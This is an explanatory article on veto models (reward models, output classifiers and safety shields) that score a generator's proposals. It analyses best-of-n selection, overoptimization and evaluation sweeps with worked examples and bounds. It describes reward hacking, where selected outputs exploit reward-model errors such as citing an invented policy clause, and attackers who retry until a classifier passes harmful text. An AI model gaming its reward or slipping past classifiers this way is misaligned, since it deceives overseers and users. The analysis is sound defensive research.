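# Veto models that must judge proposals unlike their training data

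## How a generator and a veto model work together

A veto model is a machine-learning model whose score decides which outputs or actions of another model, the generator, a system uses. The generator may be a language model that writes text or a program that steers a robot, and each output or action is called a proposal until the veto model has scored it. Developers build such pairs because judging a proposal is often easier than producing one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one. A model that learns from such comparisons can then score any number of answers that no person has read. Reward models, output classifiers, verifiers and safety critics are all veto models in this sense, whether they reject proposals or rank them.

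For example, a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether she can return headphones after five weeks if she has opened the box. A language model drafts sixteen answers, a reward model gives each draft a score, and the shop sends the draft with the highest score. The shop wants a draft with high true quality, meaning one that is correct and useful to the customer, but nobody measures true quality when the draft is sent. The score is an estimate of it, and much of the literature calls this estimate the proxy reward.

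The reward model's scores derive from comparisons. For each of many prompts, annotators (or other language models) look at two answers and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected; Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, treat this as the canonical form of the data. Developers usually fit the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

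P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A draft that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73 percent probability of being chosen over it, and a two-point lead raises this to 88 percent. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the fit, and a score of 3 means little by itself. This is a problem when the system must determine whether a draft is good enough, but not when it only has to pick the top draft.

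### Ranking, filtering and replacing

The shop's assistant uses best-of-n, which means the system draws n proposals and uses the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes this as two steps, sampling from the generator and then selecting with a score function, and neither step changes the generator. The reward model's training pairs often come from a broad mixture of people and language models. PRISM, a public dataset that Liu, Shi and Sun use as their running example, covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries and responses from 21 models. In the shop, however, the reward model scores sixteen drafts from a single model, all about headphones.

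Plain best-of-n always returns something. If all sixteen drafts misstate the returns policy, the shop still sends one of them. The developer therefore has to supply a fallback for when the system rejects every proposal or cannot judge any. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables of data. If its selector rejects every candidate, the fallback is for the generator to try again.

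An output classifier scores one proposal at a time and compares the score with a threshold. Its developers train it on examples labeled acceptable or unacceptable. To train the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic started with a written "constitution" that lays out categories of content. A language model trained only to be helpful then produced queries across those categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each, and the developers altered the examples to make them more varied. The classifier therefore learns from synthetic text, but in use it judges whatever the guarded model writes for real people, some of whom are trying to get harmful text past it.

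Some classifiers read the finished answer, and others check it as the generator writes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) covers both kinds. The streaming version labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, so the surrounding software can stop an answer partway through. However, this version has to judge unfinished text.

*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) lists four fallbacks for an answer that a classifier has flagged: rejecting it, generating it again with a firmer reminder of the instructions, passing it to a stronger verifier, and sending it to a person. *SentGuard* (2026), which covers a classifier that works sentence by sentence, adds the milder option of letting the generator continue with only high-level, safety-oriented information. Generating again is risky because each attempt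 gives the generator another chance to produce a false accept, which is a bad proposal that the veto model lets through. A filter with unlimited retries selects on the score much as best-of-n does.

A reward model can also serve as a filter, but its scores have no zero point, which makes this harder. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to treat the scores of single answers mainly as relative rankings unless someone has validated that they are calibrated, meaning that a given score represents the same quality across questions, subjects and styles.

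Shields are used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. For example, if a robot in the shop's warehouse is about to enter an aisle too narrow for two machines while another robot approaches, the shield makes it wait. Some shields rely on a learned safety critic, which is trained on records of earlier situations, the actions taken and what followed. In use, the critic evaluates the actions of an agent that may still be learning, in situations the records may not cover. Each intervention also changes the critic's later inputs, because a robot that waits meets different traffic from one that drives on.

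A moving machine cannot simply produce no output, so its fallback must also be an action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) use the lowest-risk action when no action is safe enough, though they calculate that risk from a model of the surroundings instead of training a critic to predict it.

### Three distributions

How much to trust a veto model's score depends on how closely the proposal resembles the model's training examples. Three sets of proposals matter here, and each has its own distribution, or mix of common and rare kinds. The training examples are the answers developers used to train the veto model. The generator's ordinary proposals are the drafts the shop would send if it picked at random. The selected proposals are the drafts it sends.

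Selection only changes the proportions of different kinds of drafts, since every selected draft was first an ordinary draft. Suppose some drafts promise a refund whatever the policy says, and annotators who had never read the policy tended to prefer these friendly answers. If such drafts make up 2 percent of all drafts and 10 percent of the answers sent, their density ratio is five, meaning they are five times as common after selection as before. Selection pressure is how far choosing by score moves the proposals in use away from the generator's ordinary ones. It is zero with a single draft and grows with the number of drafts, n.

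A proposal is out of distribution when it is unlike the veto model's training examples. The shop's ordinary drafts may be out of distribution even before selection, because a general dataset contains little about one shop's returns policy. Selection can widen the gap if it favors rare drafts that the training data hardly covered. But unfamiliar drafts are not necessarily bad. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticizes an earlier rule that keeps selected responses close to familiar ones for also discarding better answers slightly outside that range. Other forms of pessimism (lowering a score or limiting its influence where the veto model may be wrong) also risk discarding better answers.

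### Where the mismatch comes from

Selecting among drafts at run time creates a mismatch with the training data even if nothing else changes. A draft can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and taking the highest of sixteen scores favors both. With more drafts, the winner's score goes up, and so does the chance that it won because it was overrated.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to guide policy. The law is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate several mechanisms, two of which require only selection. In one, the score equals true quality plus random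 noise, so selecting high scores also selects noise that raises the score. Quality still rises in their simple model, but by less than the scores suggest. In the other, selection reaches a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds, and quality can fall there. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the law also applies to reward models, whose high scores go with real quality at first but are dominated by superficial features once optimization has moved out of distribution.

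Answer length is the standard example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. Overoptimization occurs when stronger selection raises the score while true quality falls. Many authors call this reward hacking, though some use that term more loosely. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, require only that the estimated reward rises without a genuine improvement.

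The mismatch can also arise because the generator changes. The developer may replace the language model with a newer one whose drafts look different. Liu, Xu and colleagues give the example of two families of open models. Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models tend to write longer responses, and a reward model fitted to one style may misjudge the other. Or the developer may train the generator against the veto model, rewarding it for high scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contrasts this with best-of-n, which can return only what the generator already samples, though it can still concentrate on a narrow exploit. Training changes what the generator samples, so a kind of output that was rare or absent in the preference data can become common, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. A shop that trains its model this way and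 then picks the best of sixteen drafts applies the same scores in both training and selection.

Changes in users or surroundings can also bring the veto model proposals unlike its training examples, even when the generator and the selection rule stay the same. For example, the shop may start to sell medicines, customers may begin to write in Portuguese, or the warehouse may get a new floor on which robots brake more slowly. Liu, Xu and colleagues distinguish shifts in the questions, such as harder problems or different wording, from shifts to another subject.

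Only the first two causes start from the veto model's scores or from the developer. In run-time selection and in training against the veto model, the change depends on the scores, so proposals tend to shift toward whatever the model overrates. Replacing the generator is the developer's decision, and the developer can test the new pair before customers use it. New customers and new products arrive independently of the scores. The veto model may become less accurate on them, but nothing directs the change toward its worst errors. However, such a change may come unannounced, and the developer may notice it late. Attackers are a special case because someone who rewords a request until the classifier lets the answer pass is selecting on the veto model's decisions, and partly controls the number of attempts.

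### What a held-out test leaves open

Developers commonly test a veto model on held-out examples, which come from the same collection as the training data but are not used in training. The test measures how often the model is right about examples of that kind. It is weak evidence of how the model will perform with a new generator or new customers, since good predictions on one distribution do not guarantee good predictions on another. The test result can also mislead because it is an average over all the examples, while the customer receives only the top-ranked draft.

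A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the difference easy to calculate. A generator can write only three answers to a prompt. A good answer (true quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each appear 49 percent of the time, and a poor one (0.4) appears 2 percent of the time. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but a spurious feature makes it rank the poor answer above both. The paper uses the example for training against a reward model, and the same figures also work for best-of-n.

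When given random pairs of different answers from this generator, the reward model ranks 92 percent of them correctly, because few pairs contain the poor answer. When it chooses among four drafts, the average true quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, since it usually picks the good answer. With sixteen drafts, the poor answer appears at least once in 28 percent of cases, and the reward model picks it every time it appears. The poor answer is then selected almost fourteen times as often as the generator produces it, which is a density ratio of almost fourteen. With a hundred drafts, the reward model picks the poor answer 87 percent of the time, and average quality drops to 0.47, well below that of a draft picked at random.

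The test examples already came from the shop's own assistant, so collecting fresh drafts from it would not have fixed the problem. The accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the reward model makes. Another reward model could reach the same 92 percent by always ranking the poor answer last but sometimes confusing the good answer with the mediocre one. More drafts would then do far less damage.

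Accuracy still matters. Malik and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for training a generator against a reward model, and they accept benchmark accuracy as a guide when a developer picks an off-the-shelf reward model for best-of-n. Liu, Xu and colleagues are more cautious, even about best-of-n. They recommend testing a reward model in the role it will have, using best-of-n scores if it will choose among drafts.

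## Calculating how strongly the system selects on the veto model's errors

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish random noise in the scores from a breakdown in the relation between score and quality. Many accounts merge the two, but the distinction matters for any calculation. Noise produces the winner's curse, in which the top score overstates the draft's quality. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bid typically exceeds the item's worth, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The breakdown comes from extrapolation, because the veto model's errors grow as drafts become less like its training data, and selection favors the drafts that the model greatly overrates.

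In the shop, the winner's curse might lead the system to pick a decent draft that scores half a point too high by luck. Extrapolation might lead it to pick a draft that cites an invented clause of the returns policy, because no annotator saw such drafts and the reward model gives all of them top scores.

A less noisy reward model weakens the winner's curse, while extrapolation calls for training examples of the unfamiliar kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining on fresh comparisons in several rounds reduces the loss from extrapolation but does not change the winner's curse.

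### How far best-of-n moves the proposals

Both mechanisms depend on how much selection changes the mix of drafts, and best-of-n limits that change. If a certain kind of draft makes up a share p of what the generator writes, the chance that at least one appears among n drafts is at most n × p. The shop can send that kind of draft only when one appears, so the density ratio never exceeds n, however the reward model scores the drafts. With sixteen drafts, a kind that makes up 1 percent of the generator's drafts can make up at most 16 percent of the answers sent.

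Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the exact distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two different answers have the same score, then

P(best-of-n sends answer y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that an ordinary draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between F and F⁻ is the generator's probability of writing y. The difference between their nth powers is at most n times as large, which gives the same cap.

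When each answer is very unlikely, the formula simplifies. Let u be a draft's score percentile, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The density ratio is then n × uⁿ⁻¹. With sixteen drafts (n = 16), the ratio is 16 at the top and about 0.0005 at the median. It passes 1 at the 83rd percentile, so selection makes the top 17 percent of drafts more common and all others rarer.

The cap covers the worst case for one kind of draft. The usual measure of selection pressure as a whole is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the natural logarithm of the density ratio over the selected drafts. The logarithm of n × uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among the winners, so

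KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.84 for 16 drafts, 3.62 for 100 and 5.24 for 512. Going from 100 to 512 drafts adds only about 1.6 because the value grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of drafts.

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent draws from one unchanged generator, that scores do not tie, and that the same answer rarely appears twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a generator writes one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most double the better answer's share, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The three-answer generator from the previous section also has a limit, 3.91. With a hundred drafts, its true KL divergence is 3.10, while the formula gives 3.62.

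The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely answer. This is usually negligible for paragraphs of text. For yes-or-no answers, or a robot choosing among ten grasps, a developer should instead compute the value from the exact distribution.

The same calculation applies to a filter that retries until a draft passes. If the filter accepts a fraction a of ordinary drafts, each accepted draft becomes 1/a times as common, and the KL divergence is log(1/a). A filter that passes only the top 1 percent has a KL divergence of 4.61, which is higher than that of best-of-100.

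These figures don't measure the quality of the selected drafts. A reward model that ranked drafts alphabetically would produce the same KL divergence as an excellent one. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, and warns against using it to rank the two.

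### Errors that occur everywhere

We can isolate the winner's curse by assuming that quality and error are independent, that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is their sum. A reward model with this much error orders 75 percent of random pairs correctly.

Among 100 drafts, the highest score averages about 3.5. The winner's quality follows from an identity that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves for normal variables. When both means are zero, it reads:

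expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning score is quality and half is luck. The winner's quality averages about 1.8, which is much better than a random draft's average of 0, but a developer who trusted the score would expect twice as much.

A noisier reward model widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality. If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, the winning score rises to 5.6 and the winner's quality falls to 1.1. A high winning score is therefore not evidence that selection works well, and scores from two reward models can't be compared without knowing how noisy each model is.

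In this model, expected quality is a fixed fraction of the score, so it keeps rising as n grows, but more and more slowly. Increasing n from 100 drafts to 1,000 raises it from 1.8 to 2.3. If a developer finds that quality drops with more drafts, normal, independent noise cannot be the whole explanation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) put a ceiling on the gain in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, then

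gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound based on K holds even for a perfect reward model. With 100 drafts, it limits the gain to 2.7 standard deviations, and a perfect model would gain 2.5.

The other term is the limit set by the training data. In this model, comparisons give no information about answers that do not appear in them, and the expected number of compared answers relevant to a prompt is at most 2pM. If that number is 200, no selection rule can gain more than about 3.3 standard deviations on average, and the data become the tighter limit at roughly 550 drafts. Real reward models generalize to new answers, so p is a loose stand-in for how far the comparisons carry over. K should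 grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant preference data, which means that ten times as many comparisons support roughly ten times as many drafts.

### Errors concentrated in rare proposals

Suppose that one draft in 1,000 wrongly gets a top score, above every normal draft, perhaps because it cites an invented clause. The shop sends such a draft whenever a batch of n drafts contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 percent with 100 drafts and 63 percent with 1,000. At 100 drafts, the density ratio is 95, close to the cap of 100.

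Only two in 1,000 random pairs contain such a draft, so a reward model that is otherwise perfect would still score 99.8 percent on an accuracy test.

The table combines this example with the previous one. It assumes that the wrongly top-rated drafts have a quality of −3, well below the average of 0, and that all other drafts follow the normal model.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (formula) | Winning score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Chance of sending an overrated draft | Winner's quality, both kinds of error |
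|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −1.1 |

With both kinds of error, the winner's quality peaks at around 60 drafts and then falls. At 16 drafts, the rare kind makes almost no difference, so a test at that size would give little warning of what happens at 512. The result also depends on how bad the overrated drafts are. If they were average (a quality of 0), the winner's quality would still be 0.8 at 1,000 drafts.

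### Retrying until something passes

A filter can fail in the same way even if it doesn't rank proposals. Suppose a customer asks about a product that the generator knows nothing about, so every draft is wrong. A classifier catches 95 percent of wrong drafts, and the system generates a new draft after each rejection. If the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that it accepts a wrong draft within ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Within twenty tries it is 64 percent, and with unlimited tries the customer is certain to receive a wrong answer.

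A developer who wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false accept over ten tries needs a classifier that accepts at most about 0.5 percent of wrong drafts. With a higher error rate, the system has to stop after fewer tries and use its fallback.

The chance of a false accept over repeated tries depends heavily on whether the classifier's misses are independent. The classifier might instead pass every wrong answer to one question in twenty and catch every wrong answer to the rest. Its miss rate is still 5 percent, but retrying doesn't raise the chance of a false accept, because the first try already settles the outcome. For any pattern of misses with a 5 percent rate on each try, the chance of a false accept over ten tries lies between 5 and 50 percent. A developer can measure the actual figure by running the full retry loop on prompts that have no acceptable answer.

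### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

The normal model is reassuring because very large errors are extremely rare in it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential function, so extreme errors remain plausible.

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an error, and the draft scores 10. If quality and error are both standard normal, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is far more likely than a quality of 0 with an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of quality. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a density that falls as the cube of its size, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is more than 30,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. The high score is then almost no evidence of quality.

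Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that quality and error are independent, and they select drafts whose scores exceed a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected drafts back to that of a random draft. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. Best-of-n follows the same pattern because its winner is in effect a random draft from those that would beat the runner-up, and the runner-up's score rises with n.

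Heavy tails also undermine the limits on KL divergence that developers often impose when training a generator against a reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the generator's answers by 1,000 points, and training raises that share to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about one point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.11. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are heavy-tailed, some generator can reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in quality.

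Squashing the scores into a fixed range would cap the reward in training. It does not help best-of-n, since any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores selects the same proposal.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined do not appear to have this problem. The researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores on text that the generator would almost never write. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the tail of the error was only inferred from the scores.

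Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is standard normal, and the reward model scores drafts exactly right unless their quality is within one standard deviation of average. For those middling drafts, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling drafts, so quality stops improving. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, the upper edge of the middling range, but the conclusion stands.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though reward models look light-tailed.

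### A bound on what best-of-n can lose

The examples so far assume a particular distribution of errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a developer can guarantee from the reward model's average error alone. They measure regret, which is how far the expected quality of best-of-n falls short of some better way of answering, called the comparator. For example, the comparator might always send one of the generator's best 2 percent of drafts, as judged by true quality. Their bound is

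regret ≲ R × C × log(R/ε²) / n + √(n × ε²)

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Quality runs from 0 to R. C is the coverage coefficient, the comparator's average density ratio relative to the generator. It is 50 for the comparator that sends the best 2 percent. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary drafts. The bound applies once n is somewhat larger than C.

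The first term falls as n grows, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good one. The second term grows with the square root of n. The density-ratio cap means that no draft becomes more than n times as common, so the mean squared error on the selected drafts is at most n × ε², and the average size of the error is at most √n × ε. With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.2 for 16 drafts and 0.5 for 100. At 400 drafts it reaches 1, which is the whole scale, so the bound no longer provides any guarantee.

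Few reward models would do this badly, because the worst case requires nearly all the error to fall on the few drafts that selection favors. A model that overrates 1 percent of drafts by 0.5 and is exact on the rest has a typical error of 0.05. If those overrated drafts always score highest, best-of-100 picks one of them 63 percent of the time. The same typical error spread evenly over all drafts would do far less harm. The bound is also too loose to predict a number in practice, and is more useful for showing the direction of each quantity's effect. With a typical error of 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 50, the first term alone exceeds the whole scale until n is about 300.

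The error term in the bound is the reward model's error on this generator's drafts for this prompt, which a held-out test may not measure.

With the best choice of n, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to ε to the power 2/3. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret that shrinks faster than ε itself, and that another method achieves this rate. If the typical error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n improves 100-fold, while the best possible guarantee improves 1,000-fold. A tighter proof would not close this gap, because for every n they construct a case in which best-of-n does as badly as the slower rate implies. The gap arises because no single value of n is both large enough to find good drafts and small enough to limit exposure to the reward model's errors.

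An exception occurs when the comparator's density ratio is bounded for every answer, not just on average. The first term then falls exponentially with n, and a well-chosen n achieves nearly the best possible rate. The comparator that sends the best 2 percent meets this condition, with a ratio of 50 for every answer it sends. Huang and colleagues expect that the largest ratio is usually far greater than the average, which would make this guarantee weak.

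### How quality changes as n grows

A bound says how bad things can get, but a developer also wants to know what path quality takes on the way. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true quality, as a function of n, either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. This gives four regimes:

- Quality improves with every increase in n.
- Quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
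- Quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- Quality declines from the start.

The three-answer generator from the previous section belongs to the reward-hacking regime.

The theorem is too broad in claiming that any bounded measure of quality can have only one turning point as n, the number of drafts, rises. Suppose that drafts in the bottom half of the scores are good, as are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and that all others are bad. If a good draft counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the average quality of the highest-scoring draft is 0.59 with one draft, 0.37 with three, 0.71 with 25 and 0.37 again with a hundred. With only one turning point, a developer could simply raise n until measured quality started to fall. Here, a developer who did that would never try 25 drafts, and one who tested only 3 and 25 would conclude that more drafts help.

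The result holds if quality, plotted against score percentile, changes direction at most once. This is plausible for a reward model that is informative over most of its range and wrong only at the top. A developer can check it by labeling a sample of drafts from each part of the score range, with extra labels near the top, where the selected drafts come from when n is large. The plot also predicts the effect of adding drafts. If quality rises with score over the whole range, more drafts always help. A drop confined to the top 1 percent begins to matter when n approaches 100.

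### Whether best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n than Huang and colleagues do. They prove that best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when n is chosen well. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of success and different measures of the reward model's error.

Huang and colleagues measure expected quality, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, the probability that the selected draft is truly better than an ordinary draft from the same generator, with ties counting as half. Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is often the more meaningful goal, because for many tasks people only compare answers, so there is no numerical quality to average.

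They measure error by pairs as well. Their pairwise error, e, is the fraction of random pairs of the generator's drafts that the reward model orders wrongly, again with an adjustment for ties. The bound has the same structure as before:

loss in win rate ≲ n × e × log(1/e) + shortfall

The shortfall is the part of the comparator's behavior that n drafts cannot reproduce, because it relies on answers the generator writes too rarely. It shrinks as n grows. The first term again comes from the density-ratio cap, since selection can make misjudged drafts at most n times as common. Sriraman and Block then prove that every method that samples and scores drafts faces a trade-off of the same form, so none can do much better in the worst case.

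A reward model can have a low pairwise error and a high mean squared error, or the reverse. If it doubles every true score, it still ranks all drafts correctly, so its pairwise error is zero and best-of-n picks the best draft, but its mean squared error may be huge. If many drafts are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their order. The pairwise error is then large and the mean squared error small, although choosing the wrong draft lowers quality very little.

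The choice of goal matters more for a developer. Best-of-n looks bad in the earlier paper when the reward model badly misjudges the quality of rare answers. These answers can greatly change the average quality, but each counts as at most one lost comparison in the win rate. Suppose that 95 percent of the time a selection rule sends an answer 0.1 better than a random draft, and 5 percent of the time it sends one that is 10 worse. Its win rate is 95 percent, but its expected quality is about 0.4 below that of a random draft. Sriraman and Block accept this limitation and prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss in expected quality.

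For a chat assistant whose answers vary mainly in style, the win rate is a reasonable goal, and tuned best-of-n is hard to beat by much. When a rare mistake would be very harmful, as with medical advice or a robot near people, expected quality is a better goal and the earlier result applies. If answers are either right or wrong, the two goals differ only by a constant factor, and both papers find that best-of-n performs well with the right n.

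The two papers also agree that too large an n does harm. In the earlier paper, the regret does grow with the square root of n in some cases. In the later one, the loss from misjudged pairs can grow in proportion to n, and Sriraman and Block say that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking. Both papers propose selection rules that avoid this. Even the favorable result assumes that the developer has found a good n, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the harm begins, especially for individual prompts.

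## Testing whether scores still track quality under selection

The bounds in the previous section depend on quantities that a developer rarely knows, such as the reward model's error on the drafts it will judge. It is easier to measure the effect of selection directly, by drawing more drafts than the system will ever need and working out which one the system would have sent at each value of n.

### Running the sweep

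1. Collect a few hundred prompts like those the system will receive, leaving out any that went into the veto model's training.
2. For each prompt, draw a pool of proposals at least four times as large as the largest n under consideration. Use the same generator and settings as the deployed system.
3. Score every proposal with the veto model.
4. Label true quality by a means that does not involve the veto model, such as an answer key, hidden tests or people who can check the facts.
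5. For each n, calculate the average score and the average true quality of the winner among n proposals drawn at random from the pool.
6. Plot both averages against n on a logarithmic axis.

Step 5 needs no actual drawing. Suppose a pool holds four drafts and n is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the top-scoring draft wins three, the second wins two and the third wins one, so their qualities get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. In a pool of N drafts, the draft with rank r, counting up from the lowest score, has the weight

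C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Tied drafts share their weights equally. Both *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and Aouad and colleagues average over subsets in this way, because the result varies much less than one from a few random batches.

The weights also show which drafts are most worth labeling. With 400 drafts per question and n = 100, the top 16 drafts carry 99 percent of the weight. The shop could label those 16 and a random 16 of the other 384, counting each random one 24 times. For 300 questions, this takes 9,600 labels, compared with 120,000 for labeling every draft.

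A pool barely larger than n gives a poor estimate. At n = 100, the shop's estimate effectively depends on about seven drafts per question, and at n = 400 it would depend on one. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that a single labeled pool gives the value of best-of-n at every n up to the pool's size. For larger n, the developer has to extrapolate.

Since reward-model scores have no zero point, the plot should show the gain over n = 1 in standard deviations. The score curve never falls as n grows, so a drop in the quality curve signals overoptimization.

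When drafts are either right or wrong, it is useful to plot a third curve showing how often n drafts include at least one right answer, which is the best any selector could do. The gap between this curve and the quality curve is due to selection, and the remaining shortfall from perfect accuracy is due to the generator. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar split, and also distinguishes verifiers that are accurate but rarely act from cautious ones that miss many correct candidates.

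### Intervals and single prompts

A common way to compute uncertainty intervals makes them too narrow. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) generated 50 images per prompt, drew 200 random subsets of each size n, and reported the standard deviation across the draws. The paper acknowledges that this underestimates the true variance, because every subset comes from the same 50 images. At n = 50 there is only one possible subset, so the interval would shrink to zero even though the estimate is weakest there.

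Resampling the questions is better. The developer draws 300 questions with replacement from the original 300, keeps each question's whole pool of drafts, and recalculates the curve. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the values at each n form the interval. This interval accounts for chance in both the choice of questions and the drafts, since each question has its own pool.

With 300 questions and right-or-wrong labels, the interval can extend almost six points either side of the curve, so a real drop of three points might go unnoticed. The developer should therefore calculate the change for each question from, say, 16 to 100 drafts and compute an interval for the average change, because that interval is often much narrower.

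Choosing the n with the highest measured quality also selects for noise, so the measured quality at that n will tend to be slightly too high (a winner's curse). The developer can avoid this bias by choosing n on half of the questions and reporting quality on the other half.

An average can also hide opposite trends. If the reward model ranks a right answer first on 60 percent of questions and a wrong one first on the rest, generating more drafts improves results on the first group and worsens them on the second. The average may barely move, although the system now fails consistently on 40 percent of questions. A list of the questions where the top-scoring draft at large n is worse than a random one is often more useful than the curve, because it shows what those questions have in common.

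### Choosing the judge

The sweep works only if the judge can recognize the errors in the winning drafts. In the earlier example with two kinds of error, the shop's winning draft out of 512 has an average quality of 0.1, because many winners cite an invented clause of the returns policy. A judge that accepted the clause as real and rated those drafts like the other winners would put the average at 2.2. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is likely to make this mistake, as is a language model that has not been shown the policy.

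Adding evidence from a related source does not necessarily help. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies coding tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise that the verifier-written tests share. The researchers kept the pool at 64 candidates and raised the number of tests from 5 to 30. Wrong selections hardly changed on one benchmark and fell only modestly on the other.

A benchmark that uses the veto model's own criterion completely hides any failure of the scores to track quality. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs with one set of unit tests and graded them with a much larger hidden set. They point out that they would not have detected the wrong programs if they had graded with the first set.

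If people cannot label everything, they can still check the judge. They should check it on the winners at the largest n, where shared errors are most concentrated, because a judge that agrees with people on ordinary drafts may still fail on the selected ones.

### Telling the winner's curse from extrapolation

When quality lags behind the score, the remedy depends on the cause. The developer can look for the cause by comparing familiar and unfamiliar drafts that have the same score.

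The developer first rates how closely each draft resembles the training examples, using a measure chosen before anyone looks at the labels. The developer then sorts the drafts into narrow score bands and compares the true quality of familiar and unfamiliar drafts within each band. Where possible, the drafts compared should come from the same prompt, because a hard prompt may produce drafts that are both unfamiliar and bad.

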